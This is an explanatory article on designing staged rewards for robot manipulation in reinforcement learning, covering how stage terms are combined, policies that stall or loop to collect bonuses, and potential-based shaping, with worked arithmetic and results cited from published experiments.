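A policy learns from differences in reward between actions. If moving the gripper slightly to the left raises the reward, the policy shifts that way. It gets no guidance when nothing the arm does changes the reward. Researchers loosely call the way the reward changes with the arm's movements its gradient, and each rule for combining the stages passes on different parts of it.

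With a maximum, only the largest term affects the reward. In PickPlace, the reaching term stops affecting it once the arm has grasped the can, as does the lifting term once the arm hovers. This suits the end of the task, when the arm may need to lower the can towards the bin. In a sum, lowering the can from full height would reduce the reward by up to 0.15. But with a maximum, progress on a later stage doesn't change the reward while an earlier term is still larger.

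In a sum, each active term keeps rewarding its own stage while the robot works on later ones. This helps when an earlier achievement has to last, such as keeping the gripper around a cube while carrying it, but is harmful when the robot has to undo an earlier stage. If PickCube's four terms were used in a task that ends with releasing the cube, without the overwrite on success, an arm holding the cube still at the goal would earn close to 4. Opening the fingers would remove both the grasp bonus and the place term, leaving about 2, and backing away would then reduce the reach term as well.

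Designers have several ways to end the pull:

- They can outbid it. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, holding the object's handle has a weight of 10, while releasing it in the right place can earn up to 50.
- They can switch the old terms off. *CoorDex* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to pick up a bottle as it walks, uses a grasp test to turn approach terms off and manipulation terms on. Holding the bottle has a weight of 100, against 50 for closeness between hand and bottle, so losing the closeness term at the grasp still leaves the robot better off.
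- They can let the old term level off. In the lunar robot's reward, the term for driving close to the target stops rising inside a certain region, which leaves the robot free to park wherever its arm works best.

A sum also exposes the robot to rewards for later stages early in the task. The loco-manipulation paper says this exposure teaches robots to move towards the target while they are still lifting. A strict highest-stage rule can discourage this overlap, because progress on the next stage earns nothing until that stage's indicator turns true. StackCube avoids this by not having a separate lifting stage. From the grasp onwards, its place term measures the straight-line distance to the final position, so a diagonal path earns reward all the way.

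Multiplying reward terms can also produce a sequence without an explicit gate. The lunar robot has to drive to a target and then position its arm, and its reward is the product of a driving term and an arm term. Far from the target, nearly all the guidance comes from the driving term. Once that term levels off, the robot can increase its reward only through the arm term.

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, uses a related formula. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe its second generation of rewards, which score each condition between 0 and 1 and combine conditions that must all hold with the Hamacher product:

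H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab)

If a is 1, the result is b, so a condition the robot has met no longer affects the result. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the result is 0.099. Raising a by 0.1 increases the result to 0.196, while raising b by the same amount increases it only to 0.100. The robot therefore gains most by improving on the condition it is furthest from meeting. In a plain sum, both improvements would add the same amount.

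A sensible default is to add terms for conditions that must still be true at the end and to overwrite terms for conditions that must stop being true before then. PickPlace does both by adding 1.0 for each object already in its bin and taking the maximum over the stages for the object the arm is working on.

### DrS: learning the terms within each stage

The highest-stage rule requires the designer to write a within-stage term for every stage. Mu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a robot can learn those terms. Their method, DrS, takes the stage indicators as given and trains a small neural network, called a discriminator, for each stage to score how promising a state is.

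Training starts by labelling each episode with the highest stage it reached. The discriminator for stage k then learns to tell states in episodes that got past stage k from states in episodes that did not. If the arm grasps an object but never gets it to the goal, every state in that episode is a good example for the reaching discriminator and a bad example for the carrying one. The reward for arriving in a state s is

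R(s) = k + α·tanh(D_k(s))

where k is the stage of that state, D_k is the discriminator's output and α is a constant. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward in stage k lies between k − α and k + α. The next stage begins at k + 1 − α, so the order holds if k + α ≤ k + 1 − α, which means α ≤ 1/2. Mu and colleagues require α to be below 1/2 and use 1/3, which leaves gaps of 1/3 between stages. With α = 0.8, a promising state in stage 0 could earn almost 0.8 while an unpromising one in stage 1 earned little more than 0.2.

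A reward learned by comparing successes with failures can be reused, because the two remain distinguishable as the agent improves. Earlier methods trained a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from expert demonstrations. As the agent improved, its behaviour became indistinguishable from the demonstrations, so the final discriminator gave no useful reward for training another agent.

Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new agents from scratch on others:

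| Task family | Objects for learning the reward | New objects | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing | 74 | About 1,600 | 100 |
| Turning taps | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Opening cabinet doors | 4 | 6 | 200 |

Over five training runs per reward, the learned reward beat the semi-sparse reward in all three task families. It performed about as well as ManiSkill's hand-written rewards at picking and placing and at turning taps. Mu and colleagues don't report that it matched the hand-written reward for cabinet doors, which ManiSkill's developers had spent more than a month on. Two older methods for learning rewards, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, never produced a success.

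The team then varied the stages for the pick-and-place task, which originally had three: approach, move to the goal and stop. Merging two of the three slowed learning, but new agents still learned the task. Keeping a separate stage for stopping worked slightly better than keeping one for approaching, perhaps because stopping abruptly is hard to learn without its own reward. With a single stage, the learned reward failed to train new agents.

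Changing the placing threshold mattered much less. The object originally counted as placed when it was within 2.5 cm of the goal, and widening this to 5 or 10 cm had no significant effect on learning. The success test stayed the same, and success still earned the highest reward. The result may not carry over to hand-written rewards, because DrS relearns its within-stage terms for each threshold, while hand-written terms stay fixed.

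In the ablation most relevant to combining stages, agents did much worse when the formula was replaced with a sum over all the discriminators, tanh(D₀) + tanh(D₁) + tanh(D₂). This supports using only the current stage's term, but the sum also drops the stage number k, so the experiment can't separate the harm of adding irrelevant terms from the harm of losing the guaranteed order. Keeping the stage number was not enough by itself, because when Mu and colleagues added the semi-sparse reward to an older kind of discriminator, which compares the agent with demonstrations, the combined reward failed to train new agents.

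### Comparisons of the rules

Direct comparisons are rare, and each one changes something besides the rule. Wang (2025), in *Knowledge capture, adaptation and composition (KCAC)*, removed the gates from an existing reward for stacking two blocks in CausalWorld, a simulation benchmark with a three-fingered robot. According to Wang, the original reward applies the terms for the top block only while the bottom block is within 2 cm of its place. The term for moving the top block sideways applies only once that block is higher than its goal. Wang started the bottom block in its place, so the first gate was open from the beginning. Even so, the agent left both blocks alone.

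Wang blames the gates because, early in training, the agent easily knocks the bottom block, which switches off the reward for the top one, and because the height gate rules out a curved path. Without the gates, the agent learned to place the top block, measured by how much the block overlapped its goal. But Wang also gave the bottom block's overlap half the weight of the top block's. With equal weights, the agent had been collecting a full reward at every step for leaving the bottom block where it started, which could explain much of its neglect of the top block. The safest conclusion is that a gate is risky if the robot is likely to close it by accident while practising the next stage. PickCube's grasp gate is less risky because the arm needs to hold the cube anyway.

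Meta-World provides a larger comparison. Its first rewards led the arm through a fixed sequence, such as moving above the object, descending, closing the gripper and rising to clear any walls. The second generation replaced the sequence with the Hamacher products. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both versions of the rewards, with one policy learning 10 or 50 tasks at once. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the algorithms.

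| Algorithm | 10 tasks, first rewards | 10 tasks, second rewards | 50 tasks, first rewards | 50 tasks, second rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

The second-generation rewards performed better every time, but they also differ in scale. On the pick-and-place task, the first-generation reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while the second has a maximum of 10 and keeps a similar scale across all tasks. McLean and colleagues think scale is the likely reason for the difference in performance, because a value function that covers many tasks is easier to learn when their rewards are of similar size. Consistent with this explanation, they found no significant difference between the two generations with MAML, an algorithm that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks and estimates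 values differently. The table is therefore better evidence for keeping rewards on one scale than for any particular rule for combining stages.

*FlowDPG* (2026) tested the parts of its reward separately but did not compare ways of combining them. Its long task includes opening a case, closing it again and putting it down, and its reward adds within-stage progress to a bonus for completing each stage. Without the progress term, the robot covered 80% of the stages by the end of the sequence, and without the completion bonus, 76%. With neither, only the bonus at the end of the task remained, and coverage fell to 60%, below that of the imitation-trained policy the robot had started from. The paper explains the 76% by arguing that, with a progress term alone, hovering near the end of a stage earns almost as much reward as finishing it. A smooth progress term therefore still needs a clear increase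 in reward at the stage boundary, which is a reason to prefer StackCube's gaps to a reward with no gap between stages.

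## When the robot stays in a stage that pays

An arm may stall if finishing the task ends the episode, even when the reward jumps clearly at every stage boundary. The final reward needed to prevent this depends on how much reward the arm could collect by waiting.

### Comparing the incomes

Suppose an arm is holding a can over the bin and earns h at every step. If it could hover for ever, its discounted total would be h/(1 − γ). Dropping the can into the bin earns a single reward B and ends the episode. Finishing is at least as good as hovering only if

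B ≥ h/(1 − γ).

The reward for hovering in robosuite's PickPlace is at most h = 0.7 per step, so with γ = 0.99, B has to be at least 70. Comparing finishing now with finishing one step later gives the same condition. Finishing now is worth B and finishing a step later is worth h + γB, so waiting is better whenever h is more than (1 − γ)B. The same comparison applies at every step, so if waiting one step is better, waiting another is too.

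If the episode continues after success and the arm earns s at every remaining step, finishing is worth s/(1 − γ) and hovering is worth h/(1 − γ), so finishing is better whenever s is greater than h. With s = 1, finishing is worth 100 and hovering 70. PickPlace's reward therefore favours finishing, but it would favour hovering if the designer ended episodes at success, perhaps to save simulation time.

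Ending the episode at success is harmless if the robot has no other reward to collect. *LEACL* (2026), which uses a language model to plan a curriculum for long manipulation tasks, reports more precise and reliable movements with a completion-only reward, particularly when success ended the episode. Agents neglected success when intermediate rewards had too much weight. However, grasping a drawer handle remained hard to learn with the completion-only reward, which is the usual drawback of such rewards.

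### What a fixed episode length changes

A robot that hovers for the remaining T steps earns h(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). For the same h and γ, this is about 54 when T is 150 and 28 when T is 50, so a shorter episode lowers the bonus needed.

That holds only if the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, where the state ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. After a truncation, the algorithm can add the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had gone on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) recommend this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* for tasks with no natural time limit. Hovering is then worth about 70 again, however short the episodes are.

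If the time limit is real and the policy knows how much time remains, the arm can collect both rewards by hovering until the last moment and then finishing. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 per step. An agent that knows the remaining time learns to jump at the last step, while one that doesn't can do no better than stay put. In the can example, with any bonus between 0.7 and 70, an arm that knows the remaining time and never misses holds the can until just before time runs out. Its success rate would be perfect, so the problem would show up only in how long it took to succeed.

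### When the next step might fail

Real transitions are slower and less certain. Suppose an attempt takes m steps at a lower reward ℓ and succeeds with probability p. After a success the arm earns s per step, and after a failure it earns f per step on average. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ, the attempt beats hovering if

ℓ(1 − γ^m) + γ^m[ps + (1 − p)f] > h.

Let h = 0.7 and s = 1 as before. Lowering the can takes 20 steps at a reward of 0.5, and a can that misses the bin rolls out of reach, so f = 0. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.818, the condition becomes 0.091 + 0.818p > 0.7, or p above 74%. An arm that gets the can into the bin 70% of the time therefore still gets a higher expected return by holding it. Once the arm learns to keep holding the can, it gets little practice at the last step.

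The threshold is much lower if the arm can recover from a miss. If it can pick up the missed can and takes 50 steps at a reward of 0.1 before it hovers again, f rises to 0.46 and the threshold falls to 52%.

### Losing reward by letting go

Many tasks end with a release, which switches off the reward for grasping. Suppose an arm earns 0.5 per step for holding a cube in its final position. If it lets go, it earns nothing for the ten steps the cube takes to settle, then 1 per step. If the cube falls, the arm earns nothing more. The table shows how likely success has to be for letting go to give a higher expected reward than holding on.

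| Discount factor γ | Arm still earns 0.5 while the cube settles | Arm earns nothing while the cube settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.90 | 50% | Never better |

With γ = 0.99 the drop hardly matters. With γ = 0.90, the arm should hold on even if every release would succeed, because the reward lost over the ten unpaid steps outweighs any later gain. The same can happen near the end of an episode, since with fewer than 20 steps left and no discounting, the arm can't earn back what it loses by letting go.

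ManiSkill's StackCube has no such drop, because the reward for having one cube on top of the other begins while the gripper still holds the upper cube. The reward is 6.75 when the cube is held motionless and 8 when it has been released and is at rest. Between these two states, the reward falls below 6.75 only if the cube is sliding faster than about 5.5 cm per second or rotating.

Letting go of the cube is still risky, because a fallen cube earns at most 2 per step, while holding on earns 6.75. An arm that couldn't recover from a fall would need at least a 79% chance of a stable stack to do as well by letting go. The "on top" reward also replaces the term for closeness to the exact target, so the arm gets no smooth reward for moving a badly centred cube to the middle. And if training ended the episode at success, the arm would earn 8 once and lose the 6.75 it could have earned on each remaining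 step.

### The Lego experiments

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, documented this kind of failure early on. Their simulated arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The team built its rewards from five parts:

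| Part | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Point between the fingertips is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks are stacked | 1.0 |
| Smooth reach | Rises as the fingers approach the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth carry | Rises as the held brick approaches the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |

Each range starts where the previous one ends, which suggests that only the highest part counts at each step. If so, an arm that held the brick perfectly in position for a whole episode would earn 75. Popov and colleagues regard a return above 100 as a sign of reliable stacking.

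Ten agents were trained on each version of the reward, first with every episode starting with both bricks on the table, then with some episodes starting with one brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | Both bricks on the table | Some starts with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | No learning | No learning |
| Grasp and stack | Slowly learns to grasp | Some agents learn to stack |
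| Reach, grasp and stack | Learns to grasp sooner, but gets no further | Better than from the table alone |
| All five parts | Learns to stack | Learns faster and more reliably |

In the third version, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1.0, so trying to stack is worthwhile if the chance of success is a little above one in four. The agents stayed at the grasp anyway, most likely because they almost never produced a stack by accident, since the reward was flat between lifting the brick and stacking it. An agent can therefore stop at a stage because the reward for finishing is too small or because it has never discovered that reward, and the two cases look the same on video.

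Popov and colleagues also describe three failures they ran into while designing the rewards. They show the failures in a video but don't say how often they occurred.

- The arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp reward accepts any hold that lifts the brick, so an arm can earn it in full with a grip from which the next stage is nearly impossible.
- The arm didn't stack the brick because the grasp reward stopped before the stack reward began. This is the drop at release.
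- The arm flipped the brick over, because the grasp reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. An arm rewarded for that has no reason to learn a real grasp.

More reward for stacking would help with the second failure. The other two call for a better grasp indicator.

### Rewards written by language models

Policies still stall when training uses far more computing power and a language model writes the reward. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write reward code, trained policies on it, and had GPT-5 revise the code after examining images and reward logs. In the ManiSkill task PlugCharger, an arm must push a charger into a socket, to within 5 mm and 0.2 radians. An early policy grasped the charger, reached the socket by step 14 and hovered in front of it until the episode ended at step 200. GPT-5 concluded that the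 reward's position and alignment terms had levelled off near the socket, leaving little incentive to push.

The first reward function printed for this task has the same weakness. Its terms other than success add up to at most 6.8 per step, and success adds 8. An arm holding the charger 1 cm from its final position can earn about 6.4 per step, and moving 5 mm closer adds only 0.17. If success ended the episode, hovering would be worth about 129 at the team's discount factor of 0.95, while inserting the charger would earn less than 15. If the episode continued after success, insertion would earn far more than hovering, and the reward's weak slope over the last centimetre would be the more likely cause of hovering.

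GPT-5's revision added a term that rises steeply over that last centimetre, so the same 5 mm adds another 0.48 to the reward. The term applies only when the arm is holding the charger and has aligned it. After five rounds of revision, the system was the only one of four methods to solve the task, though the team didn't test the new term separately. A full search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours per ManiSkill task.

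In another task, a simulated humanoid pushes a box to a target, and the printed code does end the episode at success. Success adds 8, the other terms add up to at most 1.1 per step, and γ is 0.98, so waiting yields a higher return than finishing whenever the humanoid earns more than about 0.16 per step. In one run, the humanoid left the box almost motionless near the target from step 312 to step 499 without succeeding. This is consistent with the humanoid stalling because waiting gave more reward, but doesn't prove it, because the terms logged in the run differ from those in the printed reward. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it, and the system never fixed this.

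Learned progress scores carry a similar risk. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic trap" for agents that pursue high intermediate rewards instead of the task. Rewarding only increases in progress doesn't remove the risk, because with discounting it is equivalent, up to a constant, to a reward of (1 − γ) times the current progress at every step. An arm that stops at 90% progress has already received nine tenths of the progress reward, and it could lose some of that if the last move goes wrong.

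### Remedies and their costs

The later stage's reward can start before the earlier one's stops, as in StackCube. This overlap removes the drop in reward when the arm releases the object, but the arm then earns the later reward for an unfinished state. The final success reward therefore has to be higher than the reward for that state, and the test for the later stage has to exclude placements that would collapse on release.

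*Raising later rewards.* In the can example with no recovery, the per-step success reward has to be at least 0.74/p, so an arm that succeeds one time in ten needs about 7.4. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, go much further. GPT-4 writes their intermediate rewards, and a fixed formula sets the reward for success:

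B = 10 × T × (sum of the positive bonuses at that step, or 1 if the sum is smaller)

Turcato and colleagues use episodes of 1,000 steps, so B is at least 10,000. At γ = 0.99, staying in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step has a discounted return of only 100, so a 20-step attempt has a higher expected return even if its chance of success is just over 1%. On three simple two-dimensional tasks, agents trained with this formula succeeded consistently, while agents trained on unconstrained GPT-4 rewards did so much less consistently. The comparison covered ten rewards of each kind per task, with ten training runs for each reward.

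The drawback is that the value function has to cover both tiny shaping rewards and a jump of 10,000. The formula's guarantee also assumes that every bonus is at least as large at success as it was earlier, which is false for a grasp bonus that ends at release. If that bonus were 10 per step and no other bonuses remained at success, holding the object for 1,000 steps would earn 10,000 before discounting, exactly as much as finishing.

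Lowering the earlier rewards avoids such large numbers. When Turcato and colleagues trained a point to move to a target, it learned much better with a constant bonus of 1 than with a bonus of 10, which made the differences in reward between positions relatively small.

Besides starting episodes with the brick already in the gripper, Popov and colleagues started them from later stages by running an already trained controller for a random number of steps and then letting the learner take over. With these starts, all the agents learned to stack from the success reward alone within 1 million steps, compared with just under 10 million for the staged reward from ordinary starts. The 1 million steps don't include training the first controller.

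*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniReset, a method that uses no controller or demonstrations. Episodes start in one of four kinds of situation: the gripper is away from the object, the gripper is close to it, the gripper is holding it in mid-air, or the object is at or near its goal. Every task uses the same reward, which gives up to 0.1 for reaching, up to 0.1 for closeness to the goal and 1.0 for success. Agents first learn to succeed from starts near the goal, then from starts progressively further from it. In simulation, policies with access to object positions succeeded 95% of the time at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer. Three comparison methods, each given 100 demonstrations, still struggled when starting positions varied widely.

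Yin and colleagues found that the range of starting states mattered, while moderate changes to the reward weights had little effect. But the method needs a program that finds feasible grasps, a check that each starting state is physically valid, and many parallel simulations. It may not extend to two-armed tasks or many-fingered hands, where stable grasps are harder to compute in advance.

Starting episodes in a late stage makes success more likely but doesn't change the reward for each stage. If finishing gives a reward of 1 once and ends the episode, even an arm that could finish on every attempt collects more total reward by hovering in a stage that gives 0.7 per step.

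A time penalty of c per step changes the first inequality to B ≥ (h − c)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.7, hovering over the bin gives zero net reward, so any positive bonus is enough. This works only if finishing ends the episode; otherwise the robot receives the same penalty whether it is hovering or has finished. The penalty must also apply at every step, whether or not the robot moves, since penalizing movement gives the robot another reason to stay still.

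The danger is in the earlier stages. An arm that can reach the can but not yet grasp it earns at most 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 per step, or −60 in the long run. If knocking the can off the table ends the episode, the arm earns more by knocking it off immediately. To prevent this, the designer has to let the episode continue after the can falls or penalize the fall by more than 60.

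## When the robot earns the same bonus again and again

An entry bonus removes the main reason to stall, but it makes a reward cycle possible. The arm can repeatedly release and regrasp the same can, collecting the grasp bonus each time.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose the arm collects a bonus b now and again every n steps. Its discounted total is a geometric series:

b + γⁿb + γ²ⁿb + … = b/(1 − γⁿ)

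With b = 1, n = 10 and γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 10.5. If the arm could finish the task at once, earning a single bonus B and ending the episode, looping forever would be better whenever B is below 10.5. If it has just grasped the can and the bin is still 100 steps away, B has to be about 26 for finishing to match looping, because the finishing bonus is discounted more than the next grasp bonus.

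Short loops are worth far more than long ones, and a discount factor closer to 1 raises the value of every loop. The table shows these values for b = 1.

| Steps per loop | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 | 50.3 | 500 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 20.5 |

A flickering grasp indicator belongs in the top row if it turns on every second step.

A per-step stage reward with a recomputed indicator doesn't create this loop, because the arm earns less while its fingers are open.

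If a movement reward counted speed towards the goal but ignored speed away from it, the robot could keep earning it by shaking the object back and forth. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* avoids this with the term 1 − exp(−2v), where v is the object's speed towards the goal. The term is 0.63 at v = 0.5 and −1.72 at v = −0.5, so moving the object away and back lowers the total reward.

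### The block-stacking loop

The clearest documented case in manipulation is in *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2020). A simulated arm had to stack four cubes or put them in a row. At each step, the policy used an overhead depth camera's view of the table to choose a whole action (push, grasp or place), a position and one of 16 angles. A motion planner then carried out the action.

The first reward gave 1 for a successful grasp, 1 for a successful placement and 0.1 for a push that moved something. A placement counted only if it made the stack higher or the row longer. Building a stack of four cubes takes three grasps and three placements, so it earns 6. But the arm also earns 6 by taking the top cube off a stack and putting it back three times, and it can keep repeating this to earn more.

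In one run, the arm got stuck in this kind of loop, often grasping an object and placing it again at the same spot. Its 99% grasp success rate would have looked nearly perfect on its own, but it completed no trials, even after people reset the scene by hand.

To prevent this, Hundt and colleagues defined a progress function P(s), which is the height of the stack or the length of the row divided by the target. A progress reversal is an action that lowers P. The new reward is

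R = W × (1 if the action succeeded, else 0) × (1 if P(s′) ≥ P(s), else 0)

where W is the old reward for that type of action, s is the state before it and s′ the state after. After a reversal, the arm earns zero and the training program also resets the scene. Taking the top cube off a stack of two lowers P from 0.5 to 0.25, so the grasp earns nothing and the arm never gets to put the cube back.

Two further versions build on this rule. One multiplies the reward by P(s′), so the same grasp earns more when the stack is taller. The other also adds discounted later rewards to each action's reward, but the sum stops at any action that earned zero. The table gives the lower and higher results of two runs after 20,000 training actions. Efficiency is the smallest possible number of actions divided by the number the arm used.

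| Reward | Stacks completed | Efficiency, stacks | Rows completed | Efficiency, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful actions only | 2–13% | 1–2% | 0–13% | 0–1% |
| Zero reward and reset on reversal | 90–95% | 8–23% | 94–98% | 19–43% |
| The same, multiplied by progress | 98% | 38–52% | 96–98% | 34–57% |
| The same, with later rewards added | 95–97% | 30–32% | 74–87% | 11–20% |

Hundt and colleagues summarise the effect of the reversal rule as a rise in trial success from 13% to 94%. This somewhat understates the gain, because the 13% is the best result with the first reward and the 94% is roughly the average over both tasks.

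The experiment changed the reward and the resets together, and judging by the arithmetic, both changes seem to matter. If removing the top cube earned 0 but didn't trigger a reset, the arm could put the cube back, earn 1 for raising the stack, and repeat, collecting 1 every two actions. If removing the cube triggered a reset but the reward stayed the same, the arm would still earn 1 for the grasp that undid its work.

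The rule does not prevent the robot from repeatedly picking a single cube off the table and putting it down again. This leaves P unchanged, so each grasp still earns 1. Stacking the cube earns more because the placement also earns 1. Multiplying by progress widens the gap, since a grasp earns only 0.25 when there is no stack and 0.75 when the stack is three cubes high. This may partly explain why efficiency rose.

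Kumra, Joshi and Sahin (2021), in *Learning Robotic Manipulation Tasks via Task Progress based Gaussian Reward*, come closer to separating the two changes. They also give zero reward for reversals, but reset the scene only when the task ends. In block stacking, success rose by more than 25% compared with rewarding only successful actions. Their learning rule passes no later reward back through an action that earned zero, so the robot cannot learn to take a cube off for the sake of the reward for putting it back. Zero reward can therefore work without a reset after each reversal, at least with that learning rule. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the zero reward, because the new reward also scales with progress and spreads to neighbouring gripper positions.

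Published examples from 2025 and 2026 of robot arms stuck in a loop, repeating an action to collect the same bonus, are hard to find. The closest recent case is *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), which trained agents in a grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. When agents received a fixed bonus for every pick-up and door movement, all 20 training runs ended in loops. The agents picked something up about 297 times per episode, close to the maximum of one pick-up every two steps. Their bonuses added up to 77 per episode, while solving the task earned at most 1. Agents that received each bonus only once per episode solved the task.

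### Potential-based shaping

The problem is much older than these experiments. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle-riding agent that goes in circles and a soccer robot that collects rewards for touching the ball instead of scoring. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the general reason: an agent gains by revisiting a rewarded area if it loses no reward when it leaves.

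The standard remedy, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, charges the agent for leaving. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the task's own reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The stage number can serve as the potential. Moving up a stage then earns reward and moving down costs reward. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

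(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whichever states the robot visits in between.

For a loop that returns to its starting state after n steps, the total is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀). This is zero without discounting, and slightly negative with discounting if the potential is positive. The table shows one loop with γ = 0.99, where the potential is 1 when the gripper is at the can and 2 when it holds the can. The last column shows what the robot would have earned from a plain entry bonus of 1.

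| Step | Potential before and after | F | Discounted total of F | Total with entry bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fingers | 1 → 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Hold | 2 → 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 | 0.960 | 1 |
| Open the fingers | 2 → 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01 | −0.030 | 1 |
| Wait at the can | 1 → 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 | −0.039 | 1 |

The grasp still earns 0.98, so the arm gets immediate feedback. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps of a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop. If the task continues forever, shaping adds −Φ(s₀), here −1, to the return of every policy, whether it loops or not. The loss of 0.039 is therefore not a special penalty for looping, and the best policy for the task's own reward stays the best.

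Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other reward added to transitions can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training visual agents, proves a simpler version without discounting. Suppose the reward depends only on progress before and after a step, and every loop earns zero. Let h(x) be the reward for going from 0 to x. Going back from x to 0 must then earn −h(x). Since the loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 also earns zero, the step from x to y must earn h(y) − h(x). A designer who wants loops to earn zero, without making the reward depend on earlier steps, must therefore use a difference of potentials.

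### Conditions on the potential

Shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an N-step episode. The arm can influence only the first term, which depends on where the episode ends. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops. Without this rule, suppose one ending earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while another earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. If both are one step from a start with potential 0, their shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending that earns nothing whenever γ is above about 0.1.

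Zero potential at the end can give the successful last step a lower reward than waiting. Suppose an arm holds the can over the bin, where the potential is 3, and success earns 1 and ends the episode. The final step then earns 1 − 3 = −2, while a step of waiting earns −0.03. Finishing is still better, because the penalties for waiting add up to 3 in the long run. But the algorithm has to learn this, and if its value estimates start near zero, success would at first look like a bad step.

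Grześ also sets the potential Φ to zero when an episode ends at a time limit. This is right if the algorithm treats the limit as a real end of the episode. If it treats the limit as a truncation and adds the estimated value of the last state, the designer should leave the potential unchanged. That estimate already includes −Φ for the last state, so setting the potential to zero would subtract it a second time.

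A potential can also depend on the past, for example on the furthest stage reached so far. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to potentials that depend on any set of variables. The sum still telescopes, but a value function cannot predict the next shaping reward without that history as input. The designer therefore has to include the history in the state, or the reward machine's current state if the potential is defined on that.

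Many robot rewards leave out the γ. *Grana* (2026), for instance, learns a progress score for manipulation and rewards the plain difference between one step and the next, so a setback subtracts as much as the advance added. In the four-step loop above, the arm still gains about 0.02 per round, because the penalty comes two steps after the reward and is discounted more. Looping forever would earn about 0.5, less than the 1 the arm gets for grasping once and holding on, so looping is no longer attractive. The arm still has an incentive to stall at high progress.

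### What the guarantee leaves open

Ng and colleagues' result concerns the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. Metoyer also tested a reward whose total could not exceed 0.75 per episode. The agents had "needs" that grew over time, and they earned reward for reducing these needs, for example by picking up the key. The rewards telescoped, as they do with a potential. Even so, at one of the faster growth rates, 18 of 20 agents learned to pick up the key and drop it repeatedly.

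At the fastest rate, the looping agents had an average discounted return of −0.94, although a solution worth at least 0.97 existed on every layout Metoyer checked. The loops disappeared when Metoyer switched off a part of training that rescales the learning signal in each batch. In a second task, agents made repeated pick-ups early in training, and then nearly all stopped. Counting grasps per episode is therefore worthwhile even when the reward gives no incentive to loop.

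Potential-based shaping may also speed up learning less than a designer hopes. According to Bahrpeyma, for simple algorithms that store one value per state and action, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting those values at Φ. This gives the learner a head start without changing the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much shaping helps depends on the learner's initial values and on the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make it help more. The constant matters because standing still gives a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ per step. With γ = 0.99, raising every potential by 100 lowers the reward at each step by 1 until the episode ends.

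Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also has a drawback. If only success earns a task reward, every failed episode from the same start has the same discounted return, whether the arm nearly reached the bin or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end to speed up learning, although this may change the best policy.

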